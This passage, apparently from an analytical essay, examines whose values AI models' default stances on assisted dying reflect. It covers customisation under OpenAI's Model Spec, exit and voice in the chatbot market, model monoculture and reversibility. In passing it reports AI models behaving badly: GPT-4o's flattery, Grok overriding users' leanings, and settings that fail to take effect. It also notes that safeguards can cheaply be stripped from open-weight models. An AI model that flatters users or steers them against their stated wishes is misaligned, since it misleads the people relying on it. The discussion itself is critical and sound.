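Changing the default also has to be easy, taking little attention and few clicks. How easy it is depends partly on how long a change lasts. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), under OpenAI's current rules its models should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. This helps a student who once asked for the case against assisted dying to prepare for a debate and doesn't want to keep hearing it. But a user who does want a lasting change has to know to say so.

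Making a default easy to change does little for users if the other settings don't offer a different moral stance. A settings page might offer a choice of "warm", "concise" or "playful" answers without changing the model's moral stance. Or it might let users switch off the developer's account of assisted dying only by switching off the whole topic. In both cases the developer could truthfully advertise customisation, but a user who disagreed with the stance would be no better off.

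Finally, the change has to take effect. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect its own rules, and in Pradhan and colleagues' tests, xAI's Grok often overrode the user's leaning. A user who asks for the strongest case against assisted dying and gets a half-hearted one may not be able to tell. A setting that doesn't work can then do more harm than no setting, because the user stops looking elsewhere. Two rules that KIberblick describes would help: models should not claim to have saved or forgotten something unless they know they have, and they should give full and correct answers when asked how they used a person's history.

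### OpenAI's boundaries on customisation

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is a detailed attempt to sort rules into those people can change and those they can't. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation and means helping people pursue what matters to them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that people can change, with firm limits only where needed to protect people.

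OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes hard rules that no customer can override. These mostly forbid things, such as contributing to catastrophes or direct physical harm, or breaking the law. Below them are defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, which only an explicit instruction can override. A model may adjust defaults about tone and style based on hints alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

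Under these rules, a model should approach assisted dying objectively unless someone asks it to take a side. It should not slant its answer based on a guess about what the user would like to hear. Because the request must be explicit, people who get a one-sided answer should at least know they asked for one. OpenAI gives much the same reason, saying that an explicit instruction keeps the shift "transparent and legible".

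However, the person who asked for a change may not be the person reading the answers. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can also set a perspective, and users can direct the model only within the limits the business sets. OpenAI has promised never to use its own standing instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. That promise doesn't cover a hospital chain that builds its own assistant and tells it to favour one side. The chain's patients may find that the default has already been changed and that they can't change it back.

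The limits on what users can customise are also a value choice. Suppose a terminally ill user in England believes that adults may decide when to die, and wants the model to act on that belief by giving practical help. The user can't change a setting to allow this, because hard rules on physical harm and on breaking the law forbid it. The case for such rules is strong, since a model can't reliably tell a settled decision from a crisis that will pass. But that case puts protecting people in crisis ahead of deferring to people who have made up their minds, and how to balance the two is a large part of what divides the two camps in Parliament. OpenAI itself describes deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" as inherently value-laden.

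Users can't revise the boundary, but OpenAI can. Mowshowitz noticed that the October version's explanation of what the hard rules are for puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law. That version also dropped sections headed "Love humanity" and "Be curious", which OpenAI classed as style guidance and Mowshowitz considers much more than style. So OpenAI also decides what counts as a value and what counts as style. It invites public comment, but its own staff approve the final text.

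One change went the other way. The rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions used to be a hard rule, but users can now override it. The change may make little practical difference, but it is mild evidence against the slippery slope so far.

Bounded customisation still has value, because a user who faces a few published limits has a much weaker complaint than one whose every answer is fixed. But if a user objects to one of those limits, being able to adjust everything else does not address the objection, and OpenAI owes that user a justification for the limit itself.

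### A model that mirrors each user

A developer could go further and give each user a model that shares their values, which avoids imposing one bias on everybody. Fisher and colleagues call this "reflective neutrality", after the way therapists repeat a patient's thought back to stay neutral. The opposite approach, "uniform neutrality", gives everyone consistent answers. In their comparison, reflective neutrality does well on usefulness, clarity and users' control over what they see, but badly on safety and on impartial treatment of different viewpoints.

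Mirroring does remove one imposition. A Catholic nurse and a campaigner for legalisation would each get answers that started from their own convictions, so neither could say that the developer had pushed the other's views on them.

To build such a model, though, the developer has to work out what each user's values are, and people's choices are poor evidence of that. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that preferences mix values with impulse, addiction, passing fads and social pressure. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether they are ambitious or giving in to pressure. The problem is acute with assisted dying, where a patient who leans towards it may have a considered view about autonomy or may be afraid of burdening the family. A mirroring model could mistake that fear for a value and give the patient arguments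 for acting on it. Disabled campaigners fear this kind of pressure, and a model designed to respect the patient's values would then add to it.

An AI that accurately mirrors a user's views may still entrench them. Fisher and colleagues warn that personalised systems can reinforce people's biases and reduce their exposure to opposing views, and the experiment on flattering chatbots suggests that warning users would do little to help. People who like mirroring could reply that readers have always bought newspapers they agree with, which is a fair defence when the user has asked for mirroring. It doesn't apply when a developer turns mirroring on after guessing a user's politics, because that is another default the user may never notice, and it makes them less likely to look for alternatives.

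OpenAI's rule that users must explicitly ask for a perspective allows the first kind of mirror and rules out the second. The new Spec also warns against a subtler kind, in which a model acts on its prediction of what a person would want after more reflection. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, a model may raise considerations the user has overlooked, but should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. This seems right, because the model would otherwise be overruling people based on opinions it expects them to hold later, and they would find it very hard to argue back.

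Mirroring does nothing for third parties, the people a model's judgments affect although they neither use it nor chose it. Suppose a doctor in a country where assisted dying is legal thinks it is always wrong, and uses a model that shares this view to summarize patients' options. Nothing has been imposed on the doctor, but the patient gets a summary that mentions assisted dying in half a sentence, and has no way to change the settings or even to know about them. A colleague with the opposite view would hand out the opposite summary, so what patients learn would depend on which doctor was on duty. Doctors' opinions affected patients before AI, but a single even-handed default might have offset this a little, whereas mirroring makes it worse. Edelman and colleagues write that aligning an AI system with its user's or operator's intentions cannot guarantee good outcomes for society.

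An ordinary default protects the patient only until the doctor changes it. Sunstein and Thaler suggest that planners can design defaults to benefit vulnerable third parties as well as the people choosing, but the doctor can opt out of those too. The patient needs a rule that the doctor can't switch off, such as one requiring every patient summary to describe all legal options fairly. Such a rule would limit the doctor's customisation and might well offend the doctor's conscience. OpenAI now lists "care" among its five values, which includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected, but a patient can rely on it only where the doctor can't override it.

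## When does the freedom to leave weaken a complaint, and do people have it with AI?

A user who objects to something a developer won't let anyone change may still be able to switch to another developer. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two things people can do when a firm, club or state serves them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice.

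Hirschman became interested in how leaving and complaining interact after studying the Nigerian railways. The railways stayed bad even after lorries took much of their long-distance trade in peanuts, though an economist would have expected the competition to force them to improve. Hirschman thought this was because the customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries first, and they were also the ones who would have made the most trouble for the managers if they had been stuck with the railways. The managers could tolerate the lost revenue because the state covered the losses.

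An easy exit for some users of an AI model could likewise leave others worse off. Suppose the developer that holds exclusive contracts with a region's hospices also sells a chat product. Some chat users notice that its answers leave out the disability objection to assisted dying, and they move to a rival. The developer loses a little income, along with its most observant critics. The hospice patients still get the same answers, and fewer people now complain about them.

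The option of exit can also strengthen voice, because a firm has little reason to listen to customers who could never leave. Hirschman thought loyalty was useful because loyal customers put off leaving and try to change the firm first, while still being able to threaten to leave.

### Does staying mean agreeing?

Freedom to leave might also turn staying into agreement. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory, even by travelling on its roads, tacitly consents to obey its laws while there. Someone who has consented only tacitly may give up their property and join another commonwealth. A developer could reason that nobody has to use its model, so people who keep using it have accepted its stance.

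David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave the country. He wrote that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on the ship, although he had been carried aboard asleep and would drown if he jumped off.

Hume's reply works against Locke wherever leaving would be ruinous, but the freedom to leave can still matter where people can use it without great hardship. A passenger whose ship is in harbour beside several others has less to complain about than the man at sea, whether or not staying aboard counts as consent. Kolodny's idea that an inequality matters less when people can escape it needs only this weaker claim.

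Some philosophers give exit a much larger role. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a society of many communities with different rules, some far stricter than a state's should be, that people could join or leave freely. Chandran Kukathas defended a similar view in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He would let a group run itself by illiberal rules as long as its members are free to leave, and he held that having a lot to lose by leaving makes the decision harder but doesn't make a person less free to leave. One attraction of this view is that no central authority has to judge whether each group treats its members well.

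Susan Moller Okin objected in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002) that the people who most need to leave a group are often the least able to. Girls in strongly patriarchal communities may get less schooling than their brothers, marry early and grow up believing that their role is to obey. By the time they might want to leave, they lack the money, qualifications and confidence. Okin also asked why anyone should have to give up their family and religion to escape unfair treatment within them. In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), she had applied Hirschman's ideas to marriage, arguing that the spouse who would do better after a divorce has more say while the marriage lasts.

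A small version of Okin's problem could arise with chatbots, though leaving one is very different from leaving a family. A healthy enthusiast with several subscriptions is best placed to compare what different models say about assisted dying. A man with motor neurone disease who relies on the one assistant that has learned to interpret his failing speech is much worse placed to do so, and he has more at stake.

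Kukathas may be right that someone can be free to leave even if they would lose a lot by leaving. But how much they would lose affects how strong a complaint they have if they stay. These arguments suggest four conditions for exit to weaken a complaint. There must be an alternative that differs on the point the person objects to, since Hume's sleeper gains nothing from boarding a second ship bound for the same port. The person must know about the difference. The burden of switching must be bearable for that person, not just for an average customer. Lastly, exit must be open to the people the model affects, who may not be the people who chose it.

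### Is there somewhere else to go?

Chatbot users have other large services to choose from. In February 2026, 44% of American adults said they used ChatGPT, 24% Google's Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot and 6% Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). Worldwide, ChatGPT's share of assistant users fell to 46.4% by the end of May, with Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3%, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026).

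How concentrated the chatbot market looks depends on what is counted. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share of web visits to the seven largest chatbots at 56.6% in October. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) puts its share of web and app sessions across six chatbots at over 81% in September, with no rival reaching 10%. Both estimates use Similarweb data, so the gap probably comes mostly from phone apps, which the lower figure leaves out. ChatGPT's share is lowest when users are counted, partly because a person who uses two assistants counts once for each.

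Many people seem to use a second chatbot already but ask most of their questions in one place. This fits *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis by the OECD's AI team, which treats ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as covering essentially everyone who visits a chatbot website in the countries studied, because users of the smaller sites almost always visit one of those three as well.

Using several services in parallel, which economists call "multi-homing", makes the first condition easier to meet. A daughter who distrusts a model's answer about assisted dying can take ten minutes to put the same question to a second model without giving up the one she already uses.

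Whether she would think of doing so depends on what she knows. Fisher and colleagues describe "neutrality through diversity", in which many differently biased systems coexist and people choose among them or combine their answers. They point out that this works only if people know the biases, which developers did not commonly disclose in 2025. The models that Pradhan and colleagues tested differed a great deal in how strongly they steer, but the researchers needed many paired conversations to measure this. A user who compares one answer from each of two models mostly sees differences in wording.

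Knowing about an AI's bias does seem to make people more likely to leave. When DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, those people became 0.2 standard deviations less willing to use AI again to challenge their political and economic opinions. Their trust in AI chatbots generally also fell slightly. So a warning about one company's product may lead people to avoid AI altogether, at least for that purpose, when a different model might have served them well.

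### What it costs to switch

Most chatbots are free to try, so the main obstacles to switching for an individual are habit and the loss of the assistant's memory. Someone whose assistant has stored a year of conversations about a parent's decline doesn't have to explain to it who everyone is. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that people who leave such an assistant have to teach a new one their preferences from scratch, and that the loss becomes psychological as well as practical when the memory holds intimate disclosures. This prediction is theoretical but plausible.

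Rival companies have a strong interest in making it easier to switch, and they have done so. Google's *Make the switch* (2026), a company announcement from March, describes two ways to move to Gemini. Users can paste a prompt into their old assistant, which summarizes the information it has about them, and then paste that summary into Gemini. They can also upload a file of their past chats. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* describes a similar import for Claude. Either method takes a few minutes.

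One drawback is that the old model writes the summary. If it has noted that a patient "doesn't want to be a burden", the new model will start from that reading, even if it was inaccurate or the old model helped to put the idea there. A user who leaves because of an assistant's slant could therefore carry some of that slant over to the new one.

The method also depends on the old provider's cooperation. European law gives people a right to move their data, but The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) explains that the right covers only data they supplied or that a service observed about them. It doesn't cover what the system inferred or generated, which is most of what makes an assistant's memory useful. The law also rarely forces a company to build an export button. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) is more hopeful.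 It treats the difficulty of exporting data as an engineering problem that people are already solving, but says the total effort and expense may currently be more than most users will accept.

Phones also make it harder to switch assistants. An assistant that can't read the screen or open the calendar is a poor substitute for one that can, and the operating system's maker decides who gets that access. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to rival AI services. Google has appealed, and draft terms are due in February 2027. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, supports opening phones but warns that every switch authorises another company to handle a person's private information and act for them. People who switch to escape one company's power may come under another's, and some may lose protections without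 realising it.

### When an organisation wants to leave

Switching gets much harder once an organisation has built a model into its work. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for "all lawful purposes", because it would not accept mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump announced that federal agencies would have to stop using the company's technology immediately, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Yet when American forces struck Iran in March, the command in charge was by several accounts still using Claude as its main AI tool. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* explains that Claude ran inside Maven, the software company Palantir's system for analysing intelligence and identifying targets, and was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove.

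The military always had the right to stop using Claude, but the Pentagon's order of 6 March allowed up to 180 days for removal, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that a judge who struck down the wider ban in August still left the Pentagon free to drop Claude. In September, an appeals court upheld the military's exclusion of the model.

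The Pentagon case may overstate how hard it is to switch suppliers, because a war is a bad time to replace software. But the Pentagon badly wanted to leave, and it has far more money and engineers than a hospital. A hospital that found its patient summaries slanted on assisted dying might also need months to change supplier. The Pentagon allowed itself roughly six months, which may be all that a terminally ill patient has left. A switch that slow would come too late for many of the hospital's current patients, though it would protect future ones.

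Open-weight models give people a different way to leave. A developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. A hospital with its own copy can keep using it without the developer's permission, and no later update from the developer can change its stance. The hospital can also retrain the copy if it dislikes that stance. Few individual users have the equipment or skill to run a leading model, so most benefit mainly when somebody else runs one for them.

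Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies have adopted them widely. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report that treats this as a trap. The committees' chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later spent $5 billion replacing. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) summarises the chairmen as warning that removing the models would also take several years. But in their foreword, the chairmen write that replacing the models themselves "can take months of work". They think finding the models is harder, because companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing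 where it came from.

The chairmen want Americans to buy American models, so they have a reason to stress the dangers. Some of their evidence also weakens their case. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash, two of the companies in the report, had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. A developer can't raise the price of the copy such a company already has, or cancel a contract for it. The company is still bound by its own engineering and its need for newer versions, and the chairmen report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

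People who can run a model outside its developer's control can also remove the developer's protections. The chairmen say that anyone can strip the safeguards from one leading Chinese model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The openness that lets a hospital correct a slanted answer would also let someone else remove the rules that protect a suicidal user.

### Do developers notice when people leave?

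Exit may help people who stay, if losing customers makes a developer change course. The QuitGPT campaign of 2026 is the largest test of this so far. It began as a protest against political donations by AI companies and their executives. It grew rapidly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply models for the military's classified networks within hours of Anthropic's refusal. Organisers urged people to cancel ChatGPT and recommended rivals, because they thought many users wrongly believed it had no serious competitors.

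The campaign claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, notes that this includes people who only shared a message or signed up on the website. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) reported a lower number and left open whether it was enough to matter to OpenAI. A rough calculation in The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* suggests it wasn't. If 10 million people had left, far more than any count, and 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would have lost about 500,000 subscriptions worth $10 million a month. Over a year, that would be well under 1% of OpenAI's $30 billion revenue target for that year.

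Later figures show no lasting drop in ChatGPT use. EconoTimes reported that the number of ChatGPT sessions was roughly flat from July 2025 to June 2026, then rose to a record 61 billion in September. Growth had therefore stopped well before the boycott. By November ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). New users could have offset the loss of old ones, and Claude grew quickly over the same months, though it might have done so without the boycott. Usage figures also can't show whether the bad publicity affected OpenAI's later decisions.

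Hirschman noted that when customers leave without explanation, a firm learns that something is wrong but not what. The QuitGPT campaign combined exit with voice, and at least told OpenAI what the objection was by publishing its reasons and protesting outside the company's headquarters. Someone who quietly cancels their account after a slanted answer about assisted dying gives the developer no explanation.

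User protests over retired models had more success, for a while. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people who had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner complained loudly and threatened to cancel, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. In February 2026 the company retired it from ChatGPT for good, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people. They could leave ChatGPT, but they had no exit that would let them keep GPT-4o, because OpenAI had never released its weights and nobody else could offer it. Their influence came from voice, and it weakened as their numbers fell.

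GPT-4o was also notorious for flattery, and OpenAI withdrew one update to it in April 2025 for that reason. This is a reason to doubt that competition will make models fairer. The threat of exit pushes a developer towards what its users enjoy, and people often enjoy agreement. A developer that gives users draft C, with both sides of the assisted dying debate, could lose some of them to a rival that tells them they are right.

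### When many choices are one choice

Hirschman described how competition fails completely when every firm's product has the same fault. Disappointed customers move from one firm to the next, and each firm gains about as many as it loses, so none of them learns that its customers are unhappy. If there were only one firm, the customers would at least complain to it. Researchers call a market a "monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same system, or on systems so alike that they make the same mistakes.

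Rival AI models could easily end up alike. Developers train them on much the same internet text, using similar methods, and some also draw on rivals' models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on capabilities they extracted from American models. If so, someone who leaves an American model for a Chinese one may be getting some of the same capabilities.

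Suppose each of three models has a 30% chance of leaving out the disability objection to assisted dying. If their omissions are independent, a user who asks all three will miss the objection 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the models always omit the same things, the user will miss it 30% of the time, as often as if they had asked only one model, and will be more confident because they seem to have checked.

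The best-known theoretical result is in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. The paper models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in a random order. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiters, who make independent mistakes, or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's recruiters. If both firms use the algorithm, their rankings are identical, so the firm that chooses second always gets its second choice. If both use their own recruiters, the second firm often gets its first choice, because the other firm hired someone else.

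Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general assumptions about how mistakes arise, there are algorithms more accurate than a firm's recruiters that each of two firms does better by adopting, whatever the other does. Yet when both adopt the same one, together they hire worse people than if both had relied on their recruiters. The theorem is about hiring, and people don't compete for moral advice as firms compete for candidates. But in both cases, no single buyer has a reason to preserve variety. A hospital acts sensibly when it picks the best available model, but if every hospital does so, patients who want a second opinion may be unable to get one.

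Researchers have measured how alike models are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than chance would produce. Models from the same company were especially similar, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. Models also resemble each other in their writing. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver.

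Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced, and neither examined moral stances. Assisted dying has no agreed list of right answers, so researchers can measure whether models agree on it but not whether they share an error. If all the models leaned towards legalisation because the arguments for it were better, that would not be a flaw. But an opponent would still have no alternative to switch to, so the freedom to leave would not weaken their complaint.

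The evidence is mixed on whether users have alternatives on political and moral questions. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most models leaned liberal and that the market was not yet properly varied. Pradhan and colleagues, however, found large differences in steering between models, so someone who dislikes being pushed has real alternatives. There may be fewer for someone who wants a model that starts from different moral assumptions, unless they ask for those assumptions explicitly.

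Monoculture is more serious when a model's judgments decide what happens to someone. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued that when an automated system rejects people for arbitrary reasons, such as a quirk in the data, the arbitrariness by itself often wrongs nobody. An employer who turns down applicants because of the font on their CVs is being silly, but the applicants can try elsewhere. If every employer in an industry uses the same system, the same quirk shuts the same people out of all the jobs. Creel and Hellman thought the wrong was this systematic exclusion, and suggested disrupting it, for instance by adding some randomness to the decisions, instead of trying to remove every arbitrary feature.

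Some evidence suggests that such exclusion happens with commercial systems. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups et al., 2023) examined services that classify text, images and speech. Some people's inputs got the wrong result from every available service, and improvements to individual services rarely helped them. If hospices used models with similarly correlated errors to decide who most urgently needs a bed, a patient who describes pain in an unusual way could come low on every list.

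### People who never chose the model

That patient is a third party, and more competition between developers would do little to help them. Bot Mutiny reported that an assistant Airbnb built on a Chinese model handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. A guest with a complaint about a booking has chosen a flat, and perhaps a booking site, but not a model. People also can't leave an AI they don't know they are using, and the House committees' chairmen say most Americans meet AI every day without knowing it, for example when a pharmacy texts them about a prescription.

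Third parties can sometimes exit indirectly. A dying patient whose doctor uses a model to summarise treatment options could ask for another doctor. To have a reason to ask, the patient would have to know that the doctor uses a model and that it favours some treatments over others. Switching would help only if the second doctor didn't use the same model. Hospitals usually buy software for all their staff, so the patient would probably have to change hospital, which few people can do in their last months.

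Competition may make matters worse for such patients, because developers compete to satisfy whoever chooses the model. A hospital may care most about price, or about whether its doctors like the summaries. A developer whose model described every legal option fairly, against the wishes of some doctors, could lose the contract to one whose model didn't. The hospital's freedom to leave would then weaken a protection for its patients.

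The people with most at stake in the assisted dying debate are among the least likely to use chatbots, because most people who are dying are old. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* found that only about 8% of people aged 65 and over visited the main chatbot websites in February 2026, compared with more than half of those aged 25 to 34. Surveys that also capture app users give higher figures, but even in the United States only 19% of people over 65 told Pew Research Center that they used ChatGPT. A model could still affect many dying people through a doctor's summary, through what their children read, or through a law that voters came to support partly on its advice. They have no account to cancel, and a patient who lives under such a law could escape it only by moving abroad, which Hume thought a poor peasant was not really free to do.

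## Why prefer a choice that can be undone?

People who can't leave an arrangement may still be able to get it changed. Opponents of assisted dying in the Commons lost in 2025 and won in 2026 without having to leave the country. They would have had a much stronger complaint if the first vote had settled the question for good. People who object to a model's stance likewise seem to have a weaker complaint if the stance can be changed. This holds only as long as the change undoes the harm, and often it undoes only part of it.

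### Changing a rule and undoing its effects

Andrae's *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität* (2017), a German study of political decisions with lasting consequences, distinguishes being able to correct a rule (revisability) from being able to undo what the rule has caused (reversibility). A legislature can repeal a law and still leave its effects in place.

A developer can change a rule without being able to undo its effects. Suppose a developer discovers that for a year its model has left the disability objection out of its answers on assisted dying, and retrains the model so that every new answer includes it. Retraining does nothing for a disabled man in a country where assisted dying is legal, who read an old answer, concluded that nobody like him had doubts, and has since died. Effects can also be reversible while the rule stays fixed. Even if the model keeps omitting the objection,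 a doctor who notices can tell a patient what is missing.

Irreversibility is strict when no amount of money or effort would restore the earlier options. Andrae's main example is nuclear power, because a country can close its reactors but somebody still has to look after the waste for ten thousand years. Irreversibility is practical when people could undo the effects, but only at a prohibitive cost, as with replacing a currency or turning a planned economy into a market one. A cost is prohibitive only if a whole society would prefer the alternative but is unwilling to pay for it. Andrae therefore counts buildings like Berlin's Palace of the Republic as reversible, even though dismantling it cost more than €100 million. Undoing something doesn't require restoring it exactly. A faithful replica of a demolished railway station would be enough if it served people nearly as well.

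Some effects of a model's stance on assisted dying are irreversible, including death and the months of pain a patient endures if the model talks them out of asking for help. So a developer can't find a safe answer by working out which mistake people could undo. An opponent of assisted dying might point out that a patient who waits can still choose to die later, but the waiting may be what the patient wanted to avoid.

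A choice becomes irreversible in practice more slowly. Hospices copy the model's phrasing into their leaflets, medical schools teach from its summaries, and other developers train on its output. After a few years, people could still reverse all this, but only with a great deal of work. If the model is open-weight, retraining it also doesn't change the copies that hospitals have already made.

Andrae's test of prohibitive cost works better for a state than for a patient. A hospital could phone everyone who had received a faulty summary at little expense to society as a whole, but a family that sold its house because of the summary might never recover what it lost. Because a complaint belongs to a particular person, complaints should be compared by the cost to that person.

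Andrae argues that a society does better in the long run with the reversible option. A country without reactors can build them later, but one that has run them can never again be free of the waste, even if it switches to wind and solar power. This is a good argument that the reversible option leaves more choices open, but having more choices doesn't always make a society better off. Andrae grants that nuclear power may have been more useful at the start, for instance by making electricity cheaper. A country that burned coal instead could still build reactors later, but it would also have left future generations with pollution they could not easily remove.

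### Why losing is easier when it isn't final

Andrae quotes the political scientist Adam Przeworski's remark that in a democracy "nothing is decided definitively". Przeworski argues in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that elections, laws and court rulings bind people only until someone changes them according to the rules. The losers keep the right to stand again, negotiate, lobby or go to court.

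Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, explained how the chance of winning later can keep the peace by imagining a society that settles its conflicts with a coin toss. Suppose that winning a round is worth 10 to a party, losing is worth nothing, and fighting is worth 3 a round. A party that has just lost and expects two more tosses will get 10 on average if it complies, 5 from each toss. If it fights in all three rounds it gets 9, so it complies. But if the winner can make this victory permanent, complying is worth nothing and fighting is still worth 9. Winners have a similar reason to respect the rules, since leaving office peacefully may be better for them in the long run than provoking violent resistance.

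That is an argument about avoiding bloodshed, and it offers little basis for judging whether anyone has a moral complaint. Zippelius (1987), in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, a German journal of politics and history, came closer to identifying such a complaint, arguing that a majority can't claim to be wiser just because it is larger. A minority may later become the majority, and the change in numbers would not make a foolish view wise. Zippelius thought that minorities accept decisions more readily when the majority gives up any claim to have found the truth and leaves them free to criticise the result and work to change it.

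Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, turned this into the hypothesis that an outvoted minority in the European Union is more likely to accept a decision the more clearly it can expect that decision to be reversible. Vobruba did not measure this, but described a practice that undermines reversibility. Politicians tended to treat votes against further integration as provisional and a vote in favour as final. A developer could do the same by asking a users' panel every year whether the model may favour legalisation, and no longer asking once the panel agreed.

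West Germans argued about irreversible majority decisions in the 1980s, when protesters were resisting policies that elected parliaments had approved. Nuclear power was the standard example. In 1984 the political scientists Bernd Guggenberger and Claus Offe published a collection of essays on the subject, *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the Limits of Majority Democracy"). The worry was that a majority of one generation could bind people who could never outvote it. Offe later wrote, in a passage that Andrae quotes, that nuclear waste determines the living conditions of future generations for millennia, literally as a fact of nature.

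Offe's proposals included decentralising decisions and letting citizens vote on when to hold a vote, or on whether a question was suitable for one. Another contributor, the philosopher Robert Spaemann, discussed nuclear fission and genetic manipulation in *Technische Eingriffe in die Natur als Problem der politischen Ethik* (1984). He started from the more general moral question of which side effects of an action one can reasonably expect other people to bear.

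Some critics went further, arguing that citizens consent to majority rule only for ordinary business, and that this consent ends when a minority believes its survival, safety or dignity is at stake. Zippelius replied that people might start a civil war over these questions, so they need a binding procedure more than any others do. If the majority doesn't decide them, some minority that thinks itself wiser will, and rival minorities can make the same claim. He thought dissenters should try to persuade the public and win the next election.

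Zippelius is right that somebody has to decide, but opponents of nuclear power could not have removed the radioactive waste by winning the next election. They did eventually prevail, and Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, but it still has to find somewhere to bury the waste. A sensible compromise is to let majorities decide, but to require more than a simple majority when later majorities will be unable to undo the result. Vobruba recommended this for basic questions of European integration, proposing that such decisions need a qualified majority and come with a right to leave.

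The democratic argument applies to AI only if users have some share in the next decision. Unlike an outvoted minority, most users of a model have had no vote at all. Suppose a developer promises to keep its principles under review and then reviews them in private. It can revise its rule on assisted dying, but a user who dislikes the rule has no prospect of taking part in the revision. That user may still benefit if the developer changes its mind, but lacks the fair chance of winning later that gives an outvoted minority a reason to be patient.

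### What is it worth to keep a choice open?

Economists have argued for reversible choices without relying on democracy. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to preserve a natural area or develop it when nobody knows how much people will value it in the future. People can develop preserved land later, but they can't restore a wilderness after developing it. Arrow and Fisher showed that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for preservation, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, published the same year, similarly showed that a planner who treats the average of each uncertain payoff as if it were certain will choose the irreversible option too often.

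Suppose a developer must choose between stances A and B on assisted dying for each of two years. It thinks A has a 60% chance of being right. A right stance is worth 10 a year and a wrong one is worth nothing. If the developer locks in A, it can expect 6 a year, or 12 in total.

If the developer keeps the choice open, it still starts with A and expects 6 in the first year. Between the two years, reviewers have some chance, *q*, of learning whether A is right. If they learn that A is wrong, the developer switches to B and gets 10 in the second year, minus a switching cost, *s*. If they learn that A is right, or learn nothing, it stays with A. Keeping the choice open also costs *c*, which covers expenses such as the reviewers' pay.

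The developer therefore gains from an open choice only if A is wrong and the reviewers find out. Write *p* for the chance that A is right and *V* for the yearly value of being right. Staying open pays when

*q*(1 − *p*)(*V* − *s*) > *c*

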